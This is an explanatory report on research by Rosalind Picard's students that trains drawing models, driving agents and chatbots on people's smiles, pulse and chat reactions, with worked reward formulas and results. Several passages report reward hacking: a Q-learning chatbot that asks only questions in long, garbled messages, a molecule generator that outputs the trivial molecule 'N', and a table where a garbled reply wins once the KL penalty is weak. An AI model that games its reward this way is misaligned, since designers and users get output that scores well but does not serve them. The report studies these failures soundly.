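# Emotional reactions as a reward signal: the work of Rosalind Picard's students

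## The idea of learning from emotional reactions

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers at the MIT Media Lab trained AI systems on the emotional reactions of their users. A drawing program learned from viewers' smiles and frowns, and chatbots learned from signs such as the tone of users' replies. The work came out of the Affective Computing group of Rosalind Picard, a professor who studies how computers can sense and respond to emotion. Natasha Jaques, one of Picard's doctoral students, led most of it. People show in their faces and words whether they like what a machine has done, so a machine that could read those signs might learn what people want without having to ask them.

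Jaques ran the chatbot experiments with Asma Ghandeharioun, Judy Hanwen Shen and several other co-authors. Four of the drawing experiment's seven authors worked at Google Brain, an AI research group at Google where Jaques had been an intern, according to the MIT Media Lab's profile *Natasha Jaques*. Her thesis, *Social and affective machine learning*, gathers these studies and presents them as part of a larger project on AI systems that learn socially, from people and from each other.

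### Reinforcement learning and its reward

Much of the work uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. For a music player that picks the next song, the *state* could be the time of day and the songs played so far, and the *action* is the song it picks. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action, usually given as the probability $\pi(a|s)$ of picking action $a$ in state $s$. After each song, the player receives a number called the *reward*, $r(s,a)$, which might be 1 if the listener taps a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

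The sum runs over the whole evening, because a favorite song played four times in a row may please now and annoy later. RL researchers usually count later rewards for somewhat less, by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The value of an action is then the total discounted reward that the system can expect after taking it:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r(s_{t'},a_{t'})\right]$$

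With $\gamma = 0.9$, a thumbs-up three songs from now adds 0.73 to the value of the present choice.

A video game has a score that can serve as the reward, but a music player or a chatbot has none, so its designers must get the reward from people. A thumbs-up is explicit feedback, a judgment that the listener gives on purpose. Humming along or sighing is implicit feedback, which reveals a preference even though the listener didn't mean it as a rating. Smiles, sighs and changes of pulse are affective signals, outward signs of emotion that a machine can measure. Implicit feedback also includes behavior that doesn't express a particular emotion, such as how long a person keeps chatting.

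Researchers distinguish implicit from explicit feedback in different ways. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) reserves the term "implicit" for signals that people naturally give off around others, such as facial expressions, head gestures and tone of voice, and notes that others have used it for the approval implied by silence. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2020) counts even spoken praise as implicit because it does not pass through an interface. This report treats praise intended as an evaluation as explicit, whether the person speaks it or clicks a button.

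### Picard and affective computing

Picard named the field in her 1995 technical report *Affective Computing*, defining it as computing that "relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". In Sigma Xi's *An Interview with Rosalind W. Picard* (2014), she recalled that nobody serious wanted to be associated with the word "emotion" at the time. She had been trying to build computers that could see and hear, and came to think that emotion shaped what people see and hear.

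The 1995 report contains something close to the later idea of emotion as reward. Picard imagined a computer piano teacher that watches the student's face as well as the playing. It offers harder exercises when the student plays well and looks pleased, and slows down when it detects frustration and many errors. It would "maximize pleasure and interest, while minimizing distress", which has the form of a reinforcement learning objective. Picard presented this as a thought experiment, without a learning algorithm.

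Five years later, Picard's *Toward computers that recognize and respond to user emotion* came closer to proposing this. If a computer offers help at a bad moment and the user frowns at it, a "savvy" one would infer that the user disliked the interruption, stop, note the context and learn from the feedback. Picard expected future systems to use emotion in machine learning this way, but thought it was the riskier approach because few systems at the time could adapt without making the user's frustration worse.

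The same article compares two ways of getting feedback, "self-report" and "concurrent expression", which correspond closely to explicit and implicit feedback. As an example of self-report, Matt Norwood, a member of the lab, had attached a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down to the lab's coffee machine. Each tap was recorded along with which of its 31 operating states the machine was in. Self-report gives people full control over what they communicate, but they have to stop what they are doing. Picard cited older trials in which students had a button for signaling confusion to the lecturer, but forgot to press it when they were busy trying to understand something. Concurrent expression, such as a furrowed brow, needs no pause. It also has better timing. In *Affective Computing for HCI*, Picard (1999) gave the example of a person who frowns at line three of a package label. A questionnaire at the end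 would record mild confusion, and someone would then have to work out which line had caused it.

Picard acknowledged that nonverbal signs are ambiguous and that people may dislike a machine that senses things they did not know they were showing. When her group asked nine regular users of a large software package how they would like to give emotional feedback, five wanted a button and four wanted something to hit or squeeze. None chose video, and only one chose a microphone that would pick up stress in the voice. Nine people are too few to generalize from, but their answers are some evidence against the idea that users would rather have a machine watch them than press a button.

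Hyungil Ahn, another of Picard's doctoral students, also worked on emotion and reward. In *Affective Cognitive Learning and Decision Making*, Ahn and Picard described an agent that has an "internal reward from cognition and emotion" in addition to the external reward from the world. That emotion is a mechanism inside the agent, modeled on human decision making, whereas Jaques's reward comes from the emotion of the person interacting with the agent.

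### The case against asking people

Jaques and her co-authors objected that explicit feedback takes work to give, so people give little of it. In *Learning via social awareness*, the drawing study, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) pointed out that two earlier methods of learning from human preferences both needed someone to enter judgments by hand. A system that sensed reactions could keep a person in the training loop without any extra effort from them. Their example was a home assistant that detects an angry or frustrated tone and treats it as a penalty, so that it learns not to repeat what it just did. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, the first of the chatbot studies to train on users' reactions, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) argued that pressing buttons and filing feedback reports "does not scale" to the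 amount of data that a learning system needs.

The chat page in the 2019 study let users vote each message up or down. The researchers told participants to vote, but votes were still too rare to make a good training signal. Jaques summarized the thesis work in *Congrats, Doctor!* (Computer Vision News, 2021) and wrote of people's "low adherence" to giving explicit labels.

This shows that votes were scarce on one website, not that a smile carries as much information as a vote. A large supply of reactions is of little use if most of them are about something else. The sensing approach also takes effort, because somebody must first build a detector that reads the reactions correctly. Jaques acknowledged in Computer Vision News that what stresses one person can have the opposite effect on another, and that these differences severely limited the accuracy of the group's emotion detectors until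 they fitted the models to individuals. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether easily collected but noisy reactions work better than scarce, deliberate ratings.

### A social kind of curiosity

Jaques and colleagues also wanted to use social reactions for more than saving users some clicks. Most machine learning depends on labeled examples or on a score designed for one task. To reduce this dependence, some researchers give a system an *intrinsic motivation*, a built-in drive that is useful in many settings. The best-known example is curiosity, which rewards the system for encountering something new. Another is "empowerment", a drive to be able to affect the environment. In their 2018 paper, Jaques and colleagues argued that this research had overlooked a drive that matters a great deal in people, the wish for a good reaction from others.

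The analogy draws on social learning theory, which holds that people learn much of their behavior by watching what others do and how they feel about it. Some anthropologists credit such learning with rapid human cultural evolution. An AI that could learn from social approval might similarly pick up knowledge that carries over from one task to another. The authors added that such an AI would be less likely to act against human interests.

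A smile is an "intrinsic" reward only in the loose sense that, like curiosity, it isn't tied to a particular task. A curiosity reward comes from the system's own record of what it has and has not seen, whereas a smile comes from outside and, once software has turned it into a number, works like any other reward. The comparison with human learning is looser still, because a child who watches an adult sees how to do something, while a system that receives a smile score learns only that somebody seemed pleased. The 2018 and 2019 studies also did not test the claim about generality. One improved a model that draws sketches and the other improved chatbots, but neither measured whether a system trained on reactions in one task did better at another.

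### Buttons and a robot tutor

Researchers had been training machines on human approval for years. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, a method in which a person watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval by pressing a button or saying "yes" or "no". It resembles clicker training, in which an animal learns from a sound it associates with a treat. The agent uses these signals to learn a model $\hat{H}(s,a)$ that predicts how strongly the trainer would approve of action $a$ in state $s$. It then takes the action with the highest predicted approval.

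Unlike a standard RL agent, a TAMER agent does not add up future rewards. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects when judging it, so the agent needs to pursue only immediate approval. In two test tasks, people with no technical training taught agents a good policy faster than the agents could learn one by standard methods alone. When the trainer sends no signal, the algorithm learns nothing from that moment, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or left satisfied. Jaques hoped that emotional reactions could provide a signal at such moments.

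Facial expressions had also been used as a reward signal before. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes earlier work by Joost Broekens, in which a robot learned significantly faster when a person's facial expressions added to its ordinary task reward. Each expression had a reward value fixed in advance.

The closest predecessor, by Jaques's own account, came from another group at the Media Lab, Cynthia Breazeal's Personal Robots Group. In 2016 Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues, in *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills*, reported on Tega, a furry robot about the size of a teddy bear that played a Spanish vocabulary game with preschoolers on a tablet. A phone beside the robot ran Affdex, commercial software that estimates emotion from the face. It came from Affectiva, a company that Picard (2010), in *Affective Computing*,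 a history of the field, listed as a second affiliation. The software gave two numbers: valence $v$, how positive the child's expression was, from −100 to 100, and engagement $e$, from 0 to 100. The reward was

$$r = 0.4\cdot\frac{v+100}{2} + 0.6\,e$$

After each task in the game, the robot chose one of seven responses, including excited praise, a yawn, and doing nothing. It got 50 points when the child had a neutral face and middling engagement ($v=0$, $e=50$), and 80 when the child was happy and absorbed ($v=60$, $e=80$). An RL algorithm used these points to gradually adapt the robot's choices to each child.

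The study ran for two months in three classrooms. The analysis included 18 of the 34 children, nine with the learning robot and nine with a robot whose policy never changed. From the first session to the last, average valence rose by 7 points with the learning robot and fell by 18 with the fixed one, a statistically significant difference ($p = 0.025$). With a standard error of 6 points on each figure, the rise is barely distinguishable from no change, and most of the gap comes from the decline with the fixed robot. The same software supplied both the reward and the measure of success. Gordon and colleagues found that the children learned some Spanish words, but did not report whether those with the learning robot learned more.

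By 2020, *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* listed about a dozen robot studies that used emotional reactions as rewards, including one robot that learned from laughter and another that learned from signs of discomfort. In 2018, Jaques and her co-authors believed they were the first to use implicit social feedback to improve a generative deep learning model, a neural network that produces new content such as drawings. They did not claim to have invented the idea of learning from emotional reactions.

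### The studies from 2017 to 2020

Only some of the group's work on this theme used RL.

- **2017:** Jaques, Shixiang Gu and colleagues published *Sequence Tutor*, which used RL to improve models that generate sequences. It included a penalty for drifting too far from what the model had learned from data, and Jaques and colleagues later built on that penalty for their chatbots.
- **2018:** The drawing study used facial expressions but no RL. Jaques and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one learns to produce what the other scores highly, and suggested RL as a next step.
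- **June 2019:** Ghandeharioun, Shen, Jaques and colleagues released a way to estimate how people would rate a chatbot by letting the chatbot converse with itself. This was a method of evaluation, without RL.
- **July 2019:** The first chatbot study with users' reactions as reward used offline RL, which learns from recorded conversations and makes no new trials during training.
- **2019:** Abdelrhman Saleh, Jaques and colleagues used RL to train chatbots toward goals that span a whole conversation, among them less toxic language.
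- **2020:** Jaques completed the thesis in February. Later that year the eight authors of the July 2019 study published *Human-Centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning*, again with offline RL and with rewards drawn from signals such as the sentiment of users' messages.

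## How smiles, pulse and chat replies become a reward

A learning algorithm needs a reward expressed as a number, but a person's reaction may be a changing facial expression, a racing pulse or a typed reply. The researchers had to choose which signs to measure and work out whether each one should raise or lower the reward.

### Drawing for a smile

In the 2018 drawing study, Jaques and colleagues started with Sketch RNN, a neural network that two of the co-authors, David Ha and Douglas Eck, had built earlier. It had learned from a large collection of sketches that people made in Quick, Draw!, an online game. One half of the network compresses a sketch into a code $z$, a list of 128 numbers, and the other half turns a code back into pen strokes. Random codes therefore produce new sketches of a cat, say, or a crab. The group looked for codes whose sketches would make people smile:

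1. A web page shows a sketch and films the viewer through a webcam.
2. An existing expression detector, also a neural network, measures how strongly the face shows amusement, contentment, surprise, sadness and concentration.
3. The software compares these intensities with the viewer's own average expression, because some people look sadder or more cheerful than others at rest. The result is the sketch's value, $v$.
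4. A network called the discriminator, $D$, learns to predict $v$ from the code $z$.
5. A second network, the generator $G$, learns to change a random code $z$ into a new code $z'$ with a better predicted reaction. A gate controls how much of the original code it changes.

The generator is trained to minimize the loss $-\log D(z')$, which falls as the predicted reaction improves. If $D$ gives a score between 0 and 1, raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the loss from 0.69 to 0.22. Only the discriminator needs people's reactions. Once it has learned from them, the generator can train on any number of codes without any new reactions.

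The generator in this generative adversarial network changes one code once, so unlike in RL, there is no series of actions and no future reward to add up. It also learns directly from how $D$'s prediction responds to small changes in the code, rather than by trying different actions and learning from the resulting rewards, as an RL system would.

To find out which expressions meant approval, the group first ran a pilot in which seven people viewed 30 sketches in total and rated their quality. Contentment correlated with the ratings at $r = 0.58$, accounting for about a third of their variation, and amusement correlated at 0.55. Concentration, which looks like a frown, correlated negatively (−0.58), as did sadness (−0.41). The method thus needed a little explicit feedback to establish what each expression meant. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, from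 outside the group, describes a network that learned what expressions meant from the faces of people whose pay depended on an agent's score.

For the main training data, 28 people reacted to 334 sketches, 63 to 69 of each kind of object. The group then trained the generator to increase amusement and contentment and to reduce concentration and sadness. After training, it drew cats with larger, smiling faces and whiskers, and more recognizable rhinoceroses. The original network had often drawn little more than a scribble for a rhinoceros, so some of the improvement may have come from avoiding failed drawings.

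Two double-blind tests compared the new sketches with the original network's. In the first, 76 people viewed 536 sketches in random order while their own webcams captured their expressions. All the expression measures moved in the hoped-for direction, but only the rise in amusement and the fall in sadness were statistically significant ($p < 0.05$). In the second, 79 people chose between pairs of sketches and preferred the new ones 62% of the time (2,843 choices to 1,770).

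The second test is the stronger evidence, because it doesn't use the expression detector that supplied the training signal. Jaques and colleagues reported $p < 0.0001$, using a statistical test that treats every choice as independent. Each person made about 59 choices, so the p-value probably overstates the certainty. Still, a few hundred reactions were enough to improve the drawings by a measure that the generator had not trained on.

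### What else makes people smile

Some smiles had little to do with the quality of the sketch. Jaques and colleagues noticed people smiling at the idea of an AI that draws, or at their own face on the webcam feed, and one viewer smiled broadly at a scribble. The detector also made mistakes.

The more sketches people had seen in a session, the sadder they looked ($r = 0.25$) and the less they appeared to concentrate ($r = -0.16$), so a sketch's value depended partly on when it appeared. Random ordering spread this error over both models in the tests, but a system that learned from one person over weeks would have to distinguish boredom from dislike.

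People can smile when they are frustrated. Hoque and Picard (2011), in *Acted vs. natural frustration and delight*, compared acted and real frustration. They first asked 15 office workers to describe a frustrating experience to a camera and encouraged them to show their frustration. About 90% did not smile. They then gave 27 graduate students a web form designed to annoy them. It asked for the date without giving the format, made them fill in the form again after each error, and falsely stated that 94.5% of earlier participants had finished in under two minutes. After three nearly unreadable CAPTCHAs, it asked them to explain to the camera why they had been so slow. Three students realized they were being tricked. Of the other 24, about 90% smiled, although they reported being significantly frustrated.

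Hoque and Picard considered whether the students had smiled out of politeness, but the students were alone in the room. Another possibility was that they smiled to cope. The best of five classifiers sorted acted clips into delight, frustration and neutral with 88% accuracy, but its accuracy on natural clips was only 48%. Always guessing the most common category would have given 38% on the natural clips. The samples were small, and the two groups differed in more than whether they were acting. Still, the result is a reason not to train an expression detector on actors and then use it to reward a machine that may be frustrating its users.

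The timing of a smile may help to tell frustrated smiles from delighted ones. Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012), in *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*, studied how both kinds unfold. The drawing study could not use timing because it averaged each expression over the whole time the viewer looked at a sketch.

### Rewards from drivers' bodies

Daniel McDuff was a co-author of the 2012 paper, and his MIT doctoral thesis, *Crowdsourcing affective responses for predicting media effectiveness* (2014), lists Picard as the other contributor. He and Ashish Kapoor later built a reward at Microsoft Research from the pulse of people driving a simulated car. The smiles in Jaques's study were viewers' reactions to something the machine had made, whereas McDuff and Kapoor's reward predicts what a person would feel in the agent's place. Their reward can make an agent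 cautious where a person would be nervous, but it doesn't measure whether anybody likes what the agent does.

*Visceral Machines* (McDuff and Kapoor, 2018) relies on the fight-or-flight response. When people are startled or afraid, their bodies divert blood from the skin and extremities to the muscles and vital organs, and the pulse wave at the fingertip shrinks. Four licensed drivers each steered a car through a virtual maze for about 20 minutes with a pulse sensor on one finger. A neural network then learned to predict the size of the pulse wave, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the view through the windshield. The values tended to be lower in tight turns and near walls.

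After that, no driver was needed. An RL agent drove through the maze, the network estimated a pulse for each frame, and the agent received the combined reward

$$\hat r = \lambda r + (1-\lambda)\tilde r$$

where $r$ is the ordinary task reward, such as the car's speed, and $\tilde r$ is the predicted pulse. Suppose that $\lambda = 0.25$ and the car earns a task reward of 1 for its speed. On an open stretch with a predicted pulse of 0.8, the total is 0.85. Beside a wall, with a predicted pulse of 0.2, it is only 0.40. The penalty begins before any crash, whereas a collision penalty comes too late to show which turn of the wheel caused it.

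McDuff and Kapoor tested the agent on three tasks: driving fast, getting far from the start and reaching a goal. In all three, the agent learned faster with a mixture of the two rewards than with the task reward alone. The best mixture varied, but intermediate values of $\lambda$ such as 0.25, which gives the pulse reward three-quarters of the weight, worked well. With the pulse reward alone, the agent stayed safe by hardly moving.

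The pulse network had probably learned to detect dangers other than nearby walls, such as turning too fast. In the speed task, the agent did worse when McDuff and Kapoor replaced the predicted pulse with a reward for keeping away from walls. The main results used a network fitted to one driver, but they got similar results with networks fitted to the others.

Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor (2019), in *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning*, replaced the pulse with smiles, on the theory that pleasure goes with curiosity. Five people explored a virtual maze for an average of 11 minutes each while a webcam recorded their smiles, and a network learned to predict the smiles from the view ahead. The smile score did not train an RL policy. It adjusted the choices of an existing one, which had learned to steer by imitating a human driver:

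$$a = \arg\max_a \{f(x,a) + \gamma\, h(x,a)\}$$

Here $f$ is the imitation policy's score for steering angle $a$ in view $x$, and $h$ is the smile the network predicts for looking in that direction. The factor $\gamma$, a weight rather than a discount, was 6. Each policy drove for 2,000 seconds, restarting from a random place after every collision.

| Policy | Average time before a collision | Average area covered per start | Area per second | Collisions |
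|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 53 s | 727 m² | 13.8 m² | 38 |
| Imitation and predicted pulse | 88 s | 953 m² | 10.9 m² | 23 |
| Imitation and predicted smile | 80 s | 1,059 m² | 13.3 m² | 27 |

The smile policy covered 46% more ground per start than imitation alone because it drove for longer before crashing. It covered slightly less ground per second, so the figures are better evidence of safer driving than of greater curiosity. Zadok and colleagues also chose $\gamma$ by running the same coverage experiment with different values, which favors the tuned policies. The comparison between pulse and smile is more informative. The pulse made the car more cautious, while the smile let it cover more ground but with four extra collisions.

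### Scoring a chat message

A chatbot that sees only text has neither a face nor a pulse to measure. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, scored the words instead. For emotional tone they used DeepMoji, a neural network that had learned from a huge number of tweets to predict which emojis accompany a text. Given a message, it returns a probability $p_i$ for each of 64 common emojis. The group gave each emoji a weight $w_i$, higher for happier ones, and added up the results:

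$$\text{sentiment} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} w_i\, p_i$$

Suppose there were only three emojis: a laughing face with weight 1, a blank face with weight 0 and a crying face with weight −1. A message with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would score 0.5. The researchers set the real weights by hand, after watching how DeepMoji performed on chat messages.

The other scores are simpler. The laughter score counts strings such as "ha" and "lol" in the user's reply. A bot message earns 0.5 for a question word and another 0.5 for a question mark. Two similarity scores compare the bot's message with the user message it answers. One counts shared words, and the other uses the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), a network that turns sentences with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. The bot loses points for repeating words, apart from very common ones, within a message or across the conversation.

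In an invented example, a user writes "I tried to cook tonight", the bot replies "nice, what did you cook?" and the user answers "lol, burnt pasta". The bot has already used "nice" once in this conversation. The table applies the 2020 weights to the raw scores. The sentiment and similarity scores are made up, and the rest follow from the rules above.

| Signal | Weight | Example score | Contribution |
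|---|---|---|---|
| User sentiment | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| User laughter | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Similarity in meaning (USE) | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| Word similarity | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| Bot question | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Bot sentiment | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Repetition in the conversation | 0.15 | −1 | −0.15 |
| Repetition in the message | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | | **0.26** |

If the user had answered in a neutral tone and without laughing, the same bot message would have received a reward of 0.11. In this example, repeating one word lowers the reward by as much as the user's good mood and laughter raise it.

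A fifth of the weight in this formula goes to the user's emotional reaction. Half goes to features of the bot's text, which the bot can improve regardless of how the user feels. In the 2019 version by Jaques and colleagues, about 70% of the weight depended on what users did: how positive their messages were, whether their mood improved, how much they laughed, how many words they typed and how long they stayed. The 2020 reward therefore combines emotional signals with the researchers' ideas about good conversation. The researchers tried three sets of weights and picked one by chatting with the resulting bots.

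### Using votes to choose the cues

The two versions differ because Jaques and colleagues checked their candidate scores against explicit feedback. They had computed 30 scores, and for each one they compared the averages for bot messages that users had upvoted, downvoted or not voted on in the chat page. They kept the eight in the table, which tracked the votes. The votes were too rare to train on, but they could still help show which of the plentiful signals meant approval, much as the quality ratings had in the drawing pilot.

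The group dropped conversation length from the combined reward because upvoted messages did not score higher on it than others. They dropped a score for specific, less common words for the same reason. In 2019 the group had used conversation length as a sign of engagement, giving the $n$th message in a conversation of $N$ turns a reward of $\gamma^{N-n}N$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the discount factor in the group's RL training, the ninth message of a ten-turn conversation earned 5 points and the fifth earned about 0.3.

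However, people vote on single messages, while length is a property of the whole conversation. The group had earlier found a different pattern when people rated whole conversations. *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems* (Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues, 2019) compared the 100 best-rated conversations with the 100 worst. People talked for longer and typed more words in the better ones. Their messages were also more positive and closer in meaning to the bot's, and many people left after expressing a negative feeling. Length may therefore indicate how good a conversation was without showing which messages made it good.

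### Testing the cues against ratings

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also tested whether such cues could stand in for human judges. They collected 565 ratings of 12 chatbots from people who had chatted with them. The 12 came from three network designs, each in two versions and trained on two sets of conversations. A linear regression then combined the cues into a single prediction of rated quality:

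$$M_H = M_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i M_i$$

Each $M_i$ is one cue, such as sentiment, laughter, similarity or questions, and the regression sets its coefficient $\lambda_i$. To test a chatbot, the researchers fitted the coefficients to human conversations with the other 11 chatbots. They then had the chatbot hold 100 ten-turn conversations with itself, feeding each message back as the next input, and averaged $M_H$ across them.

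These predictions correlated with people's ratings of the bots at more than 0.7 for quality and more than 0.8 for empathy, while earlier automatic measures correlated at less than 0.5. The estimates are imprecise because they come from 12 bots. With a sample of that size, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.9. The results support using several cues together as a rough guide to which existing chatbots people will like.

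Training a chatbot to maximize the same cues is riskier, because the chatbot can raise its score without improving the conversation. In the self-play conversations, constant questions and very similar messages could coincide with less varied replies and lower ratings. Ghandeharioun and colleagues intended $M_H$ for judging finished chatbots. They advised anyone who wanted to train on it to compute it from conversations with a separate, fixed model, or to add a second network that penalizes unrealistic dialogue.

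## Training chatbots on users' reactions

Jaques and colleagues trained their chatbots on recorded conversations instead of updating them after every reply, because users can teach a live bot abuse. In 2016 Microsoft had deleted a chatbot that began praising Hitler within 24 hours of its release. The group removed profanity from the recordings before training. Working from recordings let them test each new bot before the public used it. It also let them score the same messages with a different reward and train another bot without recruiting new users. Each bot took about 30 minutes to train on a single graphics card.

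The price of this safety is that the bot never gets to try anything during training, and most RL methods depend on trying things.

### Why ordinary Q-learning fails on recorded chats

For a chatbot, the state $s$ is the conversation so far and the action $a$ is the next word, which it picks from a vocabulary of 20,000. The reward arrives after the bot has finished its message and the user has answered. Q-learning, a standard RL method, trains a neural network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total discounted reward to expect after choosing word $a$. It repeatedly moves each estimate toward

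$$r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_T(s_{t+1},a')$$

where $Q_T$ is a second copy of the network that changes more slowly. The maximum is there because the bot is supposed to choose the best available word next time.

The network has to estimate the value of words that seldom or never appear in a given context in the data, which leads to overestimates. Suppose three possible next words all have a true value of 1, and the network estimates them at 0.6, 1.0 and 1.7. It uses the maximum, 1.7, to estimate the value of the word before them, so that estimate is too high, and so is the one for the word before that. With 20,000 words to choose from, some estimate will nearly always be far too high.

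In live training this optimism is useful because the bot tries the overrated word, gets a disappointing reply and corrects its estimate. An offline bot can't test its estimates this way, so training pushes it toward exactly the phrases for which it has no evidence. RL researchers call this *extrapolation error*.

### Way Off-Policy learning

Jaques and colleagues introduced the group's remedy, Way Off-Policy learning, in their 2019 preprint. "Off-policy" means that the training data come from a different policy than the one being trained. In this case, the data came from dozens of chatbots that used language quite differently from the new bot.

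The method starts from a prior model, a chatbot that has already learned from ordinary text which words tend to follow which. Both Q-networks start with this model's weights.

The method also estimates future reward pessimistically. It runs the target network five times, each time with a different random set of units switched off (*dropout*), and keeps the lowest result. If the data cover a word well, the five estimates should be close together, and taking the lowest makes little difference. If they are 1.7, 0.9, 1.2, 0.4 and 1.3, the algorithm uses 0.4, which makes the bot less likely to choose that word.

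Finally, the method charges the bot for departing from the prior model. If $p$ is the prior model's probability distribution over replies and $q$ the new policy's, training maximizes

$$L(q) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_q[r]}{c} - D_{KL}[q\,\|\,p], \qquad D_{KL}[q\,\|\,p] = \sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The second term, the KL penalty, is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows quickly when the new policy often generates text that the prior model would almost never generate. The larger the constant $c$, the less the reward counts relative to this penalty.

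If the bot only had to choose one whole reply, the best policy would have a simple form. Define

$$q^*(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{r(x)/c}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p(x)\,e^{r(x)/c}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(x)/c + \log p(x) = \log q^*(x) + \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$L(q) = \sum_x q(x)\left[\frac{r(x)}{c} + \log p(x) - \log q(x)\right] = \log Z - D_{KL}[q\,\|\,q^*]$$

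$\log Z$ does not depend on $q$, and a KL divergence is zero when its two distributions match and positive otherwise, so $L$ is highest at $q = q^*$. This best policy multiplies the prior probability of each reply by $e^{r/c}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

A hypothetical bot has three possible replies: a plain one, a joke, and a garbled string of question words that scores highest. The group used $c = 2$. The last two columns show the results for smaller values.

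| Reply | Prior | Reward | Policy, $c=2$ | Policy, $c=0.5$ | Policy, $c=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.9 | 0 | 0.768 | 0.135 | 0.00002 |
| Joke | 0.0999 | 2 | 0.232 | 0.820 | 0.043 |
| Garbled | 0.0001 | 4 | 0.0006 | 0.045 | 0.957 |

With $c = 2$, the bot jokes more than twice as often as before and still almost never gives the garbled reply. Always giving that reply would add $4/2 = 2$ to the score and subtract $\log(1/0.0001) \approx 9.2$, for a total of −7.2. The unchanged prior model scores 0.10, and the best policy scores 0.16. With $c = 0.2$, however, the bot mostly gives the garbled reply. The penalty discourages exploiting the reward, which here means scoring high in a way the designers did not want, but a large enough reward can still outweigh it.

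Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive the same formula and interpret it as updating beliefs, with the prior model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence. They also point out that without the penalty, a language model loses its variety even if the reward is perfect, because its best policy is to put all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or texts if several tie.

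A real chatbot chooses its reply word by word, so the algorithm replaces the reward in the exponent with an estimate of the total discounted future reward. The group tried two versions of the algorithm. One kept the maximum from ordinary Q-learning, while the other, Ψ-learning, replaced it with a softer average over the possible next words, weighted by the prior model, which reduces the overestimation further.

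### The penalty's origin in music

For *Sequence Tutor* (2016, published at a conference in 2017), Jaques, Gu and colleagues trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody. The network's melodies had flaws, especially repeating the same note over and over. The researchers then used RL to reward the network for following rules from a composition textbook, and penalized it for departing from the original network's predictions. They took this penalty from *KL control*, an older branch of control theory.

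The share of notes in excessively repeated passages fell from 63% to almost zero, and listeners found the new melodies significantly more pleasing. When the researchers removed the prior model and trained on the rules alone, the original network assigned the resulting notes about the same probability as randomly chosen ones.

Their second task was to generate drug-like molecules, and the model soon exploited the reward. It repeatedly generated the one-letter molecule "N", or long chains of carbon atoms that scored unrealistically well on one measure. Jaques and colleagues had to add penalties for both. The finished model produced valid molecules more often (36% against 30%), but they were simpler, and their average score for drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42.

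Both rewards were hand-written rules. The chatbot studies used the penalty when training on people's reactions instead. By the group's account, they were the first to use a pre-trained model in this way to make offline RL work. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* lists the 2017 paper as a forerunner of the penalty used in later language-model training.

### Happier users, lower ratings

For the 2020 paper, Jaques and colleagues trained over 40 chatbots on film dialogue and casual conversations from Reddit and put them on a website where people could talk to them about anything. This produced 46,061 pairs of a user message and a bot response. The researchers removed profanity, one-character replies and invalid inputs, which left 45,179 pairs. They trained the RL bots on these exchanges, starting from the best model trained on Reddit.

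They then recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person chatted with seven or eight bots for at least six turns and rated them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, so a bot's total could range from 5 to 35. The table gives these totals with 95% confidence intervals. The last column shows how positively users reacted during the chat, in standard deviations above or below average.

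| Bot | Total rating | Users' reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Prior model, before RL | 16.03 ± 1.93 | −0.04 |
| Q-learning with KL penalty | 12.18 ± 1.59 | 0.10 |
| Ψ-learning with KL penalty | 11.30 ± 1.63 | 0.25 |
| Batch Constrained Q-learning | 10.17 ± 1.29 | −0.20 |
| Q-learning with dropout estimates | 9.38 ± 1.31 | −0.12 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 8.70 ± 0.97 | 0.01 |

Ordinary Q-learning failed as the theory predicts. Part of the reward was for asking questions, so the bot asked nothing but questions, made every message as long as the software allowed, and wrote unnatural phrases such as "where did you say to me?" Batch Constrained Q-learning, a leading offline method at the time, also uses a prior model, but only to propose words for the Q-network to choose from. It got lower ratings than the bots with the KL penalty, and the difference between those bots and the other offline methods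 was statistically significant ($p < 0.005$).

The bots with the penalty wrote readable sentences and were consistently nice. In one sample chat, the bot wishes the user a great day, and the user replies that this is very sweet. The researchers noticed that training had made the bots more polite, cheerful and supportive, and they measured the change with lists of phrases, including compliments such as "you are the best". Bots trained only to make users laugh were especially cheerful. Users responded with more positive sentiment and more laughter than they did to the prior model.

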